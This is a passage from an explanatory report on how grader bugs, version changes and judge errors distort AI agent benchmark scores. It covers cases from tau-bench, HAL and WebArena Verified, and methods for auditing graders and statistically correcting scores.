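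Sometimes it is fair to count an ungraded attempt as a failure. In the SWE-bench comparison by Masters and colleagues, the agent SWE-agent submitted no code change on 50 of 500 tasks, and Agentless submitted none on 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if these attempts count as failures and by 13.3 if the scorer leaves them out. An agent that submits nothing has not fixed the bug, so 15.6 seems the better figure. By contrast, Generalist had often done the work, but the benchmark did not check it.

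Readers usually cannot tell these situations apart. Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models and found none that reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the main score. Liu proposes that leaderboards publish the share of attempts that the grader actually scored. If the result had been reported as "0.30, with 51% graded", readers would have known not to compare the two designs.

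#### How the maintainers responded

Liu reported the problem to HAL on 3 September 2026, along with double-counted costs and grader actions mixed into the saved trajectories. On 7 October a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three problems. HAL's page now describes the Generalist scores as lower bounds that readers should not compare directly with Tool-Calling's. The scores and the archived trajectories have not changed.

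Liu also reported the underlying fault to τ-bench and several re-grading problems to τ²-bench. Neither project's maintainers had replied by 3 November. A volunteer had written a fix for one of the τ²-bench problems, but the maintainers had not adopted it.

### What happens when a grader gets a new version

τ²-bench has a command for scoring old trajectories under new grading code. Liu used it on public files from three parts of the benchmark and separated the causes of the changes. The HAL result is included for comparison.

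| Tasks | Cause of the change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench banking | Fixes to the grading code | 4 of 136 pairs of agents reversed |
| τ²-bench airline | New success criteria for 14 of 50 tasks | Scores moved by −7 to +2.5 points |
| τ²-bench telecom | Faulty replay of the saved actions | Four scores fell by 59 to 82 points |
| τ-bench airline on HAL | Grading that never ran | A 13-point gap became a tie |

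Only the banking and airline changes on τ²-bench come from a new decision about which results should pass. In banking, the new code changed some verdicts from fail to pass and none the other way, which moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth among 17 entries. In airline, 77 of 800 verdicts changed, some in each direction, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places.

A software fault caused the telecom collapse. To grade a saved trajectory, the grading program repeats the recorded actions in a fresh copy of the environment. In some runs the agent also operates the customer's tools, and the program identified those runs by an exact agent name. Four files used a closely related name, so the program left out the customer's tools, and the actions that needed them had no effect. The program printed warnings but still produced a score, and one agent's score fell from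 0.99 to 0.17.

A drop that large should make anyone suspicious. Smaller changes are harder to spot because nothing in a score identifies the grader that produced it. If a leaderboard lists agent A under an old grader and agent B under a new one, the reported gap is

$$m_A^{\text{old}} - m_B^{\text{new}} = (s_A - s_B) + (e_A^{\text{old}} - e_B^{\text{new}})$$

The last bracket can be large even if each version treats all agents alike. An agent could appear to improve just because someone scored it again after an update. τ²-bench's release notes warned that banking scores were not comparable across versions, but listed the airline changes without such a warning.

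HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard has scores from two kinds of grading in one column. The top entry, Claude Code with Opus 4.5, has an automated score of 77.8% and a note giving 95.5% after manual checking. The next entry, which uses Sonnet 4.5, has an automated score of 62.2% and no manually checked score. The top entry leads by 15.6 points on automated scores, or by 33.3 points if its manually checked score is used instead. The 33.3-point lead is not a fair comparison, because grading errors may also have lowered the Sonnet 4.5 agent's score.

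HAL's team explains the correction in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The grader accepted numbers within a range based on three manual runs of each task. If those runs gave identical results, the range had no width, so the grader rejected tiny rounding differences. Other tasks had more than one valid interpretation. The team re-marked eight tasks by hand and removed another because its data had disappeared from the web. These errors were much less apparent when the team built the benchmark and the best agents scored around 20%, so a fixed grader can become less fair to the leading agents as they improve.

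The cleanest remedy is to re-grade every agent's saved trajectories under one version, but those trajectories must record only what the agent did. Liu found the grader's reference actions mixed into 68% of 2,334 airline records on HAL. Replaying the stored actions reproduced the original verdict in 70% of the records Liu could test this way, and in 92% after Liu removed the grader's actions.

Re-grading old runs is not enough if the tasks themselves have changed. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that the update fixed 28 of the benchmark's 89 command-line tasks. Some had instructions that did not match their tests, and others gave agents too little time or computing power to finish a valid solution. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that several previously unsolved tasks now have successful runs. A run that stopped at the old resource limit has no finished work to re-grade, so the agent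 has to attempt the task again.

When re-grading or re-running is impractical, leaderboards can at least list results from different versions separately. τ²-bench has put older and newer results on separate tabs since its 2.0 release. Liu also recommends naming the grader version beside every score and publishing a before-and-after table whenever a grader changes.

### How these shifts compare with sampling noise

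Even a perfect grader would give an agent a somewhat different score on a different sample of tasks. For one attempt at each of $n$ independent tasks, the standard error of a success rate $s$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

Inspect Evals, a library of benchmark code from the UK AI Security Institute, reports a success rate of 0.825 for GPT-5 on τ²-bench's retail tasks, with a standard error of 0.036. The standard error formula gives the same value for 114 tasks. The 95% interval is therefore about 7 points either way, and the official leaderboard's 0.816 is well inside it.

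Many of the grader effects are no larger than ordinary noise. On 50 airline tasks, an agent that succeeds half the time has a standard error of 7 points with one attempt per task, so even the largest shift from the new airline criteria is about one standard error. HAL's two designs changed places only for Gemini 2.0 Flash, where Generalist ended 10 points ahead. With about 41 conversations for each design, the standard error of that difference is also about 10 points, so the new order is no more certain than the old one.

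The 13-point gap on HAL is harder to dismiss because it comes from the pooled results of nine models. Some leaderboards are also now precise enough for small shifts to matter. Snorkel AI reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Terminal-Bench 2.1 with 87.4%, plus or minus 1.8 points. A shift as large as the 4.2-point spread between BrowseComp's graders would be more than twice that margin.

The two kinds of error also behave differently, so comparing their sizes is not enough. Re-grading applies two rules to the same outputs, so luck in the agent's runs cannot explain the change. The change could still differ on other tasks, and the intervals from Wang and colleagues estimate by how much.

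Running more tasks reduces sampling noise but not systematic grading errors. In the example with the terse and verbose agents, the grader gives the worse agent a lead of 5 points. If the two scores are treated as independent, that lead has a standard error of about 4 points on 300 tasks, so a careful reader would call the result a tie. On 5,000 tasks the standard error falls to 1 point, and the wrong ranking looks almost certainly correct.

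Even grader error that is equal for all agents makes real differences harder to detect. It shrinks the reported gap while the noise stays roughly the same, so detecting the gap takes about

$$\frac{1}{(1-\alpha-\beta)^2}$$

times as many tasks. For a grader with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.20$, that is 1.8 times as many. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) found the same dependence in a related problem, where a statistical test uses a judge's verdicts to decide whether a model is safe enough. With the judge's true positive rate fixed at 95%, the test became less likely to recognize a safe model as the false positive rate rose.

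## How can a grader be built and tested, and a score corrected?

Running more tasks does not fix a biased grader, but a better answer format can prevent many grading errors. *WebArena Verified* audited all 812 WebArena tasks, repaired faulty references and ambiguous instructions, and replaced substring matching and the LLM judge with typed comparison of structured answers.

### From a sentence to labeled fields

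One WebArena task asks for the full address of every US international airport within a 60 km drive of Niagara Falls. ServiceNow's *Data Schema Changes*, part of the new benchmark's documentation, gives an answer to this task in each format.

| | WebArena | WebArena Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer | Free text | A JSON object, in which every value has a label |
| Content | A sentence that names one airport and its address | `"action": "retrieve"`, `"status": "SUCCESS"` and a list of two airports |
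| Location of the Buffalo airport | "Holtz Drive, Town of Cheektowaga, Erie County, New York, 14225" | `"state": "New York", "zip_code": "14225"` |

The original task didn't define "full address", so agents had to guess what to include. The new one specifies three fields (name, state and zip code), so the grader can compare each value with the reference instead of searching for it in a sentence. The old answer also seems to have been incomplete, since the new example lists a second airport.

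The grader compares each field's value according to its type. In an example from ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, an agent reports monthly order counts under "Jan", "Feb" and "March", and the grader converts these to full month names before comparing them.

Agents must also state what kind of task they did and how it ended. Under the old rules, an agent asked to retrieve data could pass by just opening the right page, because the grader checked only the page's address. The new grader also requires the agent to report a retrieval. For impossible tasks, the agent must give a specific status code, such as the one for missing data, so an empty reply should no longer pass when the reference is "N/A".

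Some tasks had no answer that a program could check, so the developers rewrote them. In an example from ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*, "What are the main criticisms of this product?" became a request for the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. The new task is easy to grade, but it tests whether the agent can filter by rating rather than recognize a criticism.

The abstract of *WebArena Verified* reports about 11% fewer false negatives on one baseline agent, but doesn't specify whether this is a relative drop or a drop in percentage points. If the old grader wrongly failed 20% of correct results, a relative drop of 11% would lower that rate to 17.8% and add less than one point to the score of an agent that solves 40% of its tasks. A drop of 11 percentage points would lower the rate to 9% and add 4.4 points. The wording fits a relative drop better. The abstract gives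 no matching figure for false positives, so it is weak evidence of how much more accurate the new grader is overall.

### Valid work that the new checks miss

For tasks that change a website, WebArena Verified searches a recording of the browser's network traffic for the request that a successful agent should have sent. Anyone can re-grade a run from the recording without setting up the website again. But the check counts only one way of doing the task as success.

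In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with Baya, an agent that writes a program and carries out the task through an application programming interface (API). Baya can create the requested forum post without sending the browser request that the grader expects, so the grader would fail a correct run. Chow and colleagues kept the revised tasks but went back to WebArena's checks of the answer text and the website's final state, and corrected some references by hand.

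Going back to the old text checks also means accepting answers with extra content again. For tasks that change something, checking the final database is probably better, because the result doesn't depend on the steps the agent took or how it worded its answer. This requires a working copy of the website, or at least a saved copy of its data.

The mixed grading is unlikely to explain Baya's lead in the study. Baya completed 77.8% of the tasks, compared with 66.7% for the better of two conventional agents. The conventional agents could also pass tasks through WebArena Verified's traffic check, which Baya could not.

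Chow and colleagues also rejected 42 of the 623 single-site tasks they considered (6.7%) as ambiguous, underspecified or impossible to complete reliably. The earlier audit had covered all of these tasks, so even a complete audit can leave faults, or at least room for disagreement.

### Testing a grader with known answers

Developers often check a grader by giving it the reference answer and confirming that the answer passes. Shi, Sharma and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, found that this test can miss serious faults (*Who Grades the Graders?*, 2026). They generated 603 programs to grade office work such as spreadsheets and memos, and all 603 gave the reference a perfect score. They then corrupted the most important number in the documents for 38 tasks, and none of the corrupted documents failed.

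In 25 of the 38 cases, the score stayed perfect. In the other 13, an individual check caught the wrong number, but the overall score fell by only 0.4% to 10.7% because it averaged many checks. Shi and colleagues recommend failing any document whose headline figure is wrong, whatever its other scores.

A test set therefore needs wrong answers as well as right ones. The table lists a basic set for graders of text answers. It uses the shampoo question, where the reference answer is "3 November 2022", and a made-up question whose reference answer is 1200.

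| Test answer | Example | Verdict it should get | A rule that gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty reply | No text and no action | Fail | A database check on an impossible task |
| Every candidate | All four order dates | Fail | Substring match |
| Negated answer | "It was not 3 November 2022." | Fail | Substring match |
| Hedged answer | "3 November 2022 or 8 December 2021" | Fail | Substring match |
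| Near miss | "13 November 2022" | Fail | Substring match without word boundaries |
| Paraphrases | "Nov 3, 2022"; "The last order was on 3 November 2022." | Pass | Exact match |
| Reformatted number | "1,200"; "1200.0"; "twelve hundred" | Pass | Exact match |
| Right answer with a true aside | "3 November 2022; the order before that was on 8 December 2021" | Pass | A rule that forbids the other dates |

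Some of these verdicts depend on the task. If the question asks for every order date, the full list is the right answer. If it asks for a date and nothing else, the benchmark's builders should decide, before they see any agent's scores, whether a full sentence fails. Number parsing needs its own tests, and where a task sets a tolerance, the test set should include one number just inside it and one just outside.

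An LLM judge should also grade the same answer several times. The judge that Shi and colleagues used scored three identical copies of one output at 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. It is also useful to check that the judge receives everything it has to grade. The same judge gave a perfect financial memo only 0.5 because the software that prepared the document for grading had left out the charts. The score rose to 0.98 once a vision model processed them.

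### Auditing real runs with human labels

Test answers show which errors a grader can make. To measure how often it makes them with a particular agent, people have to read that agent's runs and decide which ones really succeeded.

The auditors should sample passes and failures separately. If an agent passes only 5% of its tasks, a random sample of 200 runs would contain about ten passes, too few to show how many passes are wrong. Suppose the grader in the running example, with its reported rate of 35%, has graded 1,000 tasks. It passed 350 and failed 650, and the auditors label 100 of each:

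- 9 of the 100 passes turn out to be wrong (9%, with a 95% interval of 5% to 16%).
- 12 of the 100 failures turn out to be right (12%, with an interval of 7% to 20%).

With $m$ for the reported rate, $u$ for the share of passes that are wrong and $f$ for the share of failures that are wrong, the true success rate is

$$s = m(1-u) + (1-m)f = 0.35 \times 0.91 + 0.65 \times 0.12 = 0.397$$

The same labels give the false positive and false negative rates:

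$$\alpha = \frac{m\,u}{1-s} = 0.05, \qquad \beta = \frac{(1-m)\,f}{s} = 0.20$$

The intervals are roughly 2% to 8% for $\alpha$ and 11% to 28% for $\beta$. For these 1,000 tasks, the estimate of 39.7% has a margin of error of about 4 points. If the auditors had labeled 200 tasks at random and ignored the grader, the margin would have been about 6 points.

An audit that reviews only failed runs can raise the score but cannot lower it. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) reviews every failed run and changes the verdict if the agent clearly met the requirements, but it never reviews the passes. In the example above, that method would raise the score from 35% to 42.8%, which is about 3 points too high.

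Its rules for weighing evidence are worth copying, though. Reviewers rely first on the state of the website and its records, then on screenshots, then on the results of the agent's actions, and then on its final answer. The agent's notes and reasoning come last and never override what the reviewers can observe. This order protects the labels from a common error of LLM judges, believing the agent's own account.

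Labelers should not know the grader's verdict, and they should see passes and failures in mixed order so they can't guess it. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, a 2026 paper on software for brain-imaging analysis, describes a manual check of 272 randomly sampled verdicts in which reviewers disagreed with the judges on only 11. But the check compared each item with the recorded verdict, and people who start from a verdict may be inclined to accept it.

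#### When an audit finds no errors

That check confirmed all 12 sampled verdicts on one benchmark and all 15 on another. Neither result shows that the judges are always right. If a grader's true error rate is $r$, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ independent checks is $(1-r)^n$. The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of such luck is

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 12 and 15 checks, the exact limits are 22% and 18%. To bring the limit down to 1%, an auditor needs about 300 checks without an error.

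The precision of an audit depends on how many relevant cases it contains. Only wrong results can reveal false positives, so if an audit of 300 runs includes 30 wrong results and the grader passes none of them, the grader's false positive rate could still be about 10%.

### Correcting the score

When a grader's error rates are already known, its raw score is enough to estimate the true one. The formula for the reported rate from the first section can be rearranged as

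$$m = \alpha + s(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

Subtracting $\alpha$ and dividing by $1-\alpha-\beta$ gives

$$s = \frac{m-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the running example,

$$s = \frac{0.35-0.05}{1-0.05-0.20} = \frac{0.30}{0.75} = 0.40$$

When the error rates are only estimates, the formula can give an impossible negative rate, which happens if the reported rate is below the estimated $\alpha$. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often pairs of review comments make similar points. Its classifier wrongly labeled 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs (3.2%) as similar, so the corrected share was set to zero whenever the raw share fell below 3.2%.

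#### How uncertain the corrected score is

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected score. Let $n$ be the number of graded tasks, $n_w$ the number of labeled results that were truly wrong and $n_r$ the number that were truly right. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{s}) \approx \frac{\dfrac{m(1-m)}{n} + (1-s)^2\dfrac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n_w} + s^2\dfrac{\beta(1-\beta)}{n_r}}{(1-\alpha-\beta)^2}$$

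The terms in the numerator reflect the limited numbers of tasks, labeled wrong results and labeled right results. The denominator magnifies all of them as $\alpha+\beta$ approaches 1. The table shows the effect for an agent that truly solves 40% of tasks, with 500 graded tasks and 100 labeled results of each kind.

| α | β | 1 − α − β | Reported rate | 95% margin of the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
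| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 35% | ±8 points |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 40% | ±15 points |
| 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 45% | ±32 points |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 49% | ±83 points |

In the second row, the raw score happens to be exactly right, so the correction only adds noise. In the last row, the margin of error covers every possible success rate. When $\alpha+\beta$ equals 1, the grader passes right and wrong results equally often, and no formula can recover the true rate from its verdicts. The GPT-4.1 mini judge that passed about 92% of badly handled customer requests was close to this case.

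Even with a fairly good grader, correcting a score with too few labels can make it less accurate. For the grader in the first row, the raw score is typically off by 5.4 points, nearly all of it bias. The corrected score is typically off by 4.0 points with 100 labeled results of each kind, but by 5.8 with only 30 of each.

The best division of labels between right and wrong results depends on the reported rate. Lee and colleagues show that, for a fairly accurate judge, the shortest interval comes from

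$$\frac{n_w}{n_r} \approx \frac{1-m}{m}\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{\beta}}$$

In the running example, this ratio is about 0.9, so the two numbers are nearly equal. If the same grader reports a score of only 10%, the ratio rises to 4.5, because most results are then wrong and false positives on them cause most of the error. Auditors can only aim for such a ratio, because they don't know which results are right until they label them.

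The human labels could also estimate the success rate directly, without any grader. Lee and colleagues compared this with using the labels to correct the score of a judge that can grade an unlimited number of results at no cost. If the judge's two error rates are equal, the correction beats human labels alone only when both rates are below about 15%. With rates of 10%, it helps only when the true success rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, was accurate enough for the correction to help, but GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

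### Each agent needs its own error rates

Labels are expensive, so it is tempting to measure a grader's error rates once and use them for every agent. The terse and verbose agents from the previous section, with true rates of 50% and 45% and reported rates of 46% and 51%, show what can go wrong. Applying the terse agent's error rates (2% and 10%) to both scores corrects the terse agent to 50%, but gives the verbose one

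$$\frac{0.51-0.02}{1-0.02-0.10} = 0.557$$

The wrong agent's lead grows from 5 points to 5.7. Correcting the verbose agent's score with its own error rates of 15% and 5% gives the right score, 45%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a much larger failure on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. It compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered exam questions rather than working as agents. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points, estimated from Mistral Large's verdicts, with 95% intervals.

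| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Math (true lead +0.3) | Biology (true lead +4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |

On biology, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put the better model 33 points behind, with an interval far from the true value. $1-\alpha-\beta$ was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty, but it required twice as many labels and produced an interval too wide to be useful.

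Fiedler recommends reporting $1-\alpha-\beta$ for each model and the difference between them. A large difference is a clear warning against sharing error rates between models. A small difference is weaker evidence that sharing is safe, because the intervals for math were consistent with no difference and the shared correction was still in the wrong direction.

Correcting two scores separately often leaves the comparison between them inconclusive. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) did this for two experimental conditions and carried the uncertainty in the error rates through to the result. The interval for the difference included zero, so the study did not treat the difference as a finding. Separate correction can also make a comparison worse, as it did for Wang and colleagues' two web agents.

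### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, uses human labels to measure the average difference between people and the grader, without estimating $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In its simplest form, the estimate is the grader's score on all tasks plus that average difference on the labeled ones:

$$\hat{s} = m + (h - m_L)$$

Here $h$ is the success rate on the labeled tasks as judged by people, and $m_L$ is the rate on the same tasks as judged by the grader. Suppose people pass 82 of 200 randomly chosen runs (41%), while the grader passes 72 of the same 200 (36%) and 35% of the full set. The estimate is 0.35 + (0.41 − 0.36) = 0.40, or 40%.

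PPI++, a refined version, rearranges the formula and adds a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat{s} = h + \lambda(m - m_L)$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the simple version, and setting $\lambda = 0$ uses only the human labels. The method chooses the weight that minimizes the variance, about 0.8 for the grader in the example. The weight approaches zero as $1-\alpha-\beta$ does, so a useless grader does little harm to the estimate, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula would magnify its errors. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* found PPI++ more efficient than Rogan–Gladen for pass/fail verdicts.

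The labels have to come from the agent under test and from a sample with the same success rate as the full run. Suppose a developer reuses labels from an earlier version of the agent that solved 20% of its tasks. At that rate the example grader's wrong passes and wrong failures cancel, so the average difference is zero and the simple version leaves the new score at 35%. Rogan–Gladen still gives 40% if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have not changed. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, but their argument depends on the error rates staying the same. Fiedler's results and those on coding agents in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* make that doubtful.

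Most versions of the method also assume that people choose the labeled tasks by a fixed rule. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that this assumption fails when earlier labels determine which comparison to label next, and develops a version for that case. An auditor who keeps labeling until a lead looks convincing would also break the assumption.

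A poor judge also limits how much the method can help. On MMLU-Pro biology, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 excluded the true value. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used a classifier to select the verdicts likely to match people's, because GPT-5.2 agreed with people on just 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots. This may help with a weak judge, but it still requires human labels to train the classifier.

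### What a report should state

A reader can judge a score only if the report explains how the grader produced it. For the imaginary run, a useful report would contain:

| What to state | Imaginary example |
|---|---|
| Matching rule | Typed comparison of one date field; full code published |
| Grader version | 2.0.0, with a checksum of the code |
| Share of runs graded | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Reported success rate | 35% |
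| Error rates for this agent | False positives 5% (2% to 8%), false negatives 20% (11% to 28%), from 200 blind labels |
| Corrected success rate | 39.7% (35% to 44%) |
| Score under a strict and a lenient rule | 31% and 43% |

For an LLM judge, the matching rule includes the model and the full prompt. WebArena Verified already saves the grader's version in every result file, along with checksums that would reveal even a small change to the grader's code or the tasks. It also saves the agent's answer before and after normalization, so a reader can see what the grader compared. Task versions matter too, since the hard subset has 137 tasks in the abstract of *WebArena Verified* but 258 in the documentation.

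A paper can state in one sentence what share of its runs were graded. For example, *Web$hell* (2026), which describes an interface for web agents, reports results on 789 of WebArena Verified's 812 tasks and explains that the other 23 needed a copy of Wikipedia that its team could not download.

A score can change considerably depending on how ungraded answers are counted. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about language teaching. Its grading program could read only 97 of the 137 answers from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, and 52 of those were right. Leaving out the unread answers gives a score of 53.6%, and counting them as wrong gives 38.0%. When an LLM judge graded them, the score was 48.9%. The same step raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 92.2% to 94.2%. The benchmark records which method graded each answer, so readers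 can separate the program's scores from those that include the judge's grades.

The gap between a strict and a lenient score shows how much the result depends on the matching rule. The true success rate lies between the two scores if the strict rule never passes a wrong answer and the lenient rule never fails a right one, but neither condition is certain to hold. The answers that the two rules grade differently are good ones for people to label, because each label shows which grade is right. Auditors also need to label some of the answers that both rules grade the same way, because both grades can be wrong.

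Published papers rarely give this much detail. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older, single-answer tests. They gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well it disclosed each of five things: the benchmark and grader version, the software around the model, the model settings, the cost and the types of failure. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older tests 0.66. SWE-bench and GAIA scored lowest, at 0.20 each. Seven of the eight agent papers got half credit for identifying the benchmark and its grader, and none reported what it cost to run the models.

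A single auditor did the scoring, and Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi say that another auditor could reasonably change two or three of the scores. They examined the papers that introduced the benchmarks, not later papers that report scores on them. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) covers more recent practice, although not only for agents. Of 227 papers that used an LLM to compare systems, 146 (64%) gave both the name of the judge model and the number of test items.

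Full marks in the audit of twelve papers would not show that a grader is accurate. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi provide a template for a file that would accompany each published score. The template has a field for the grader's version but none for its error rates. Four more fields could record the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the number of human labels behind each rate.
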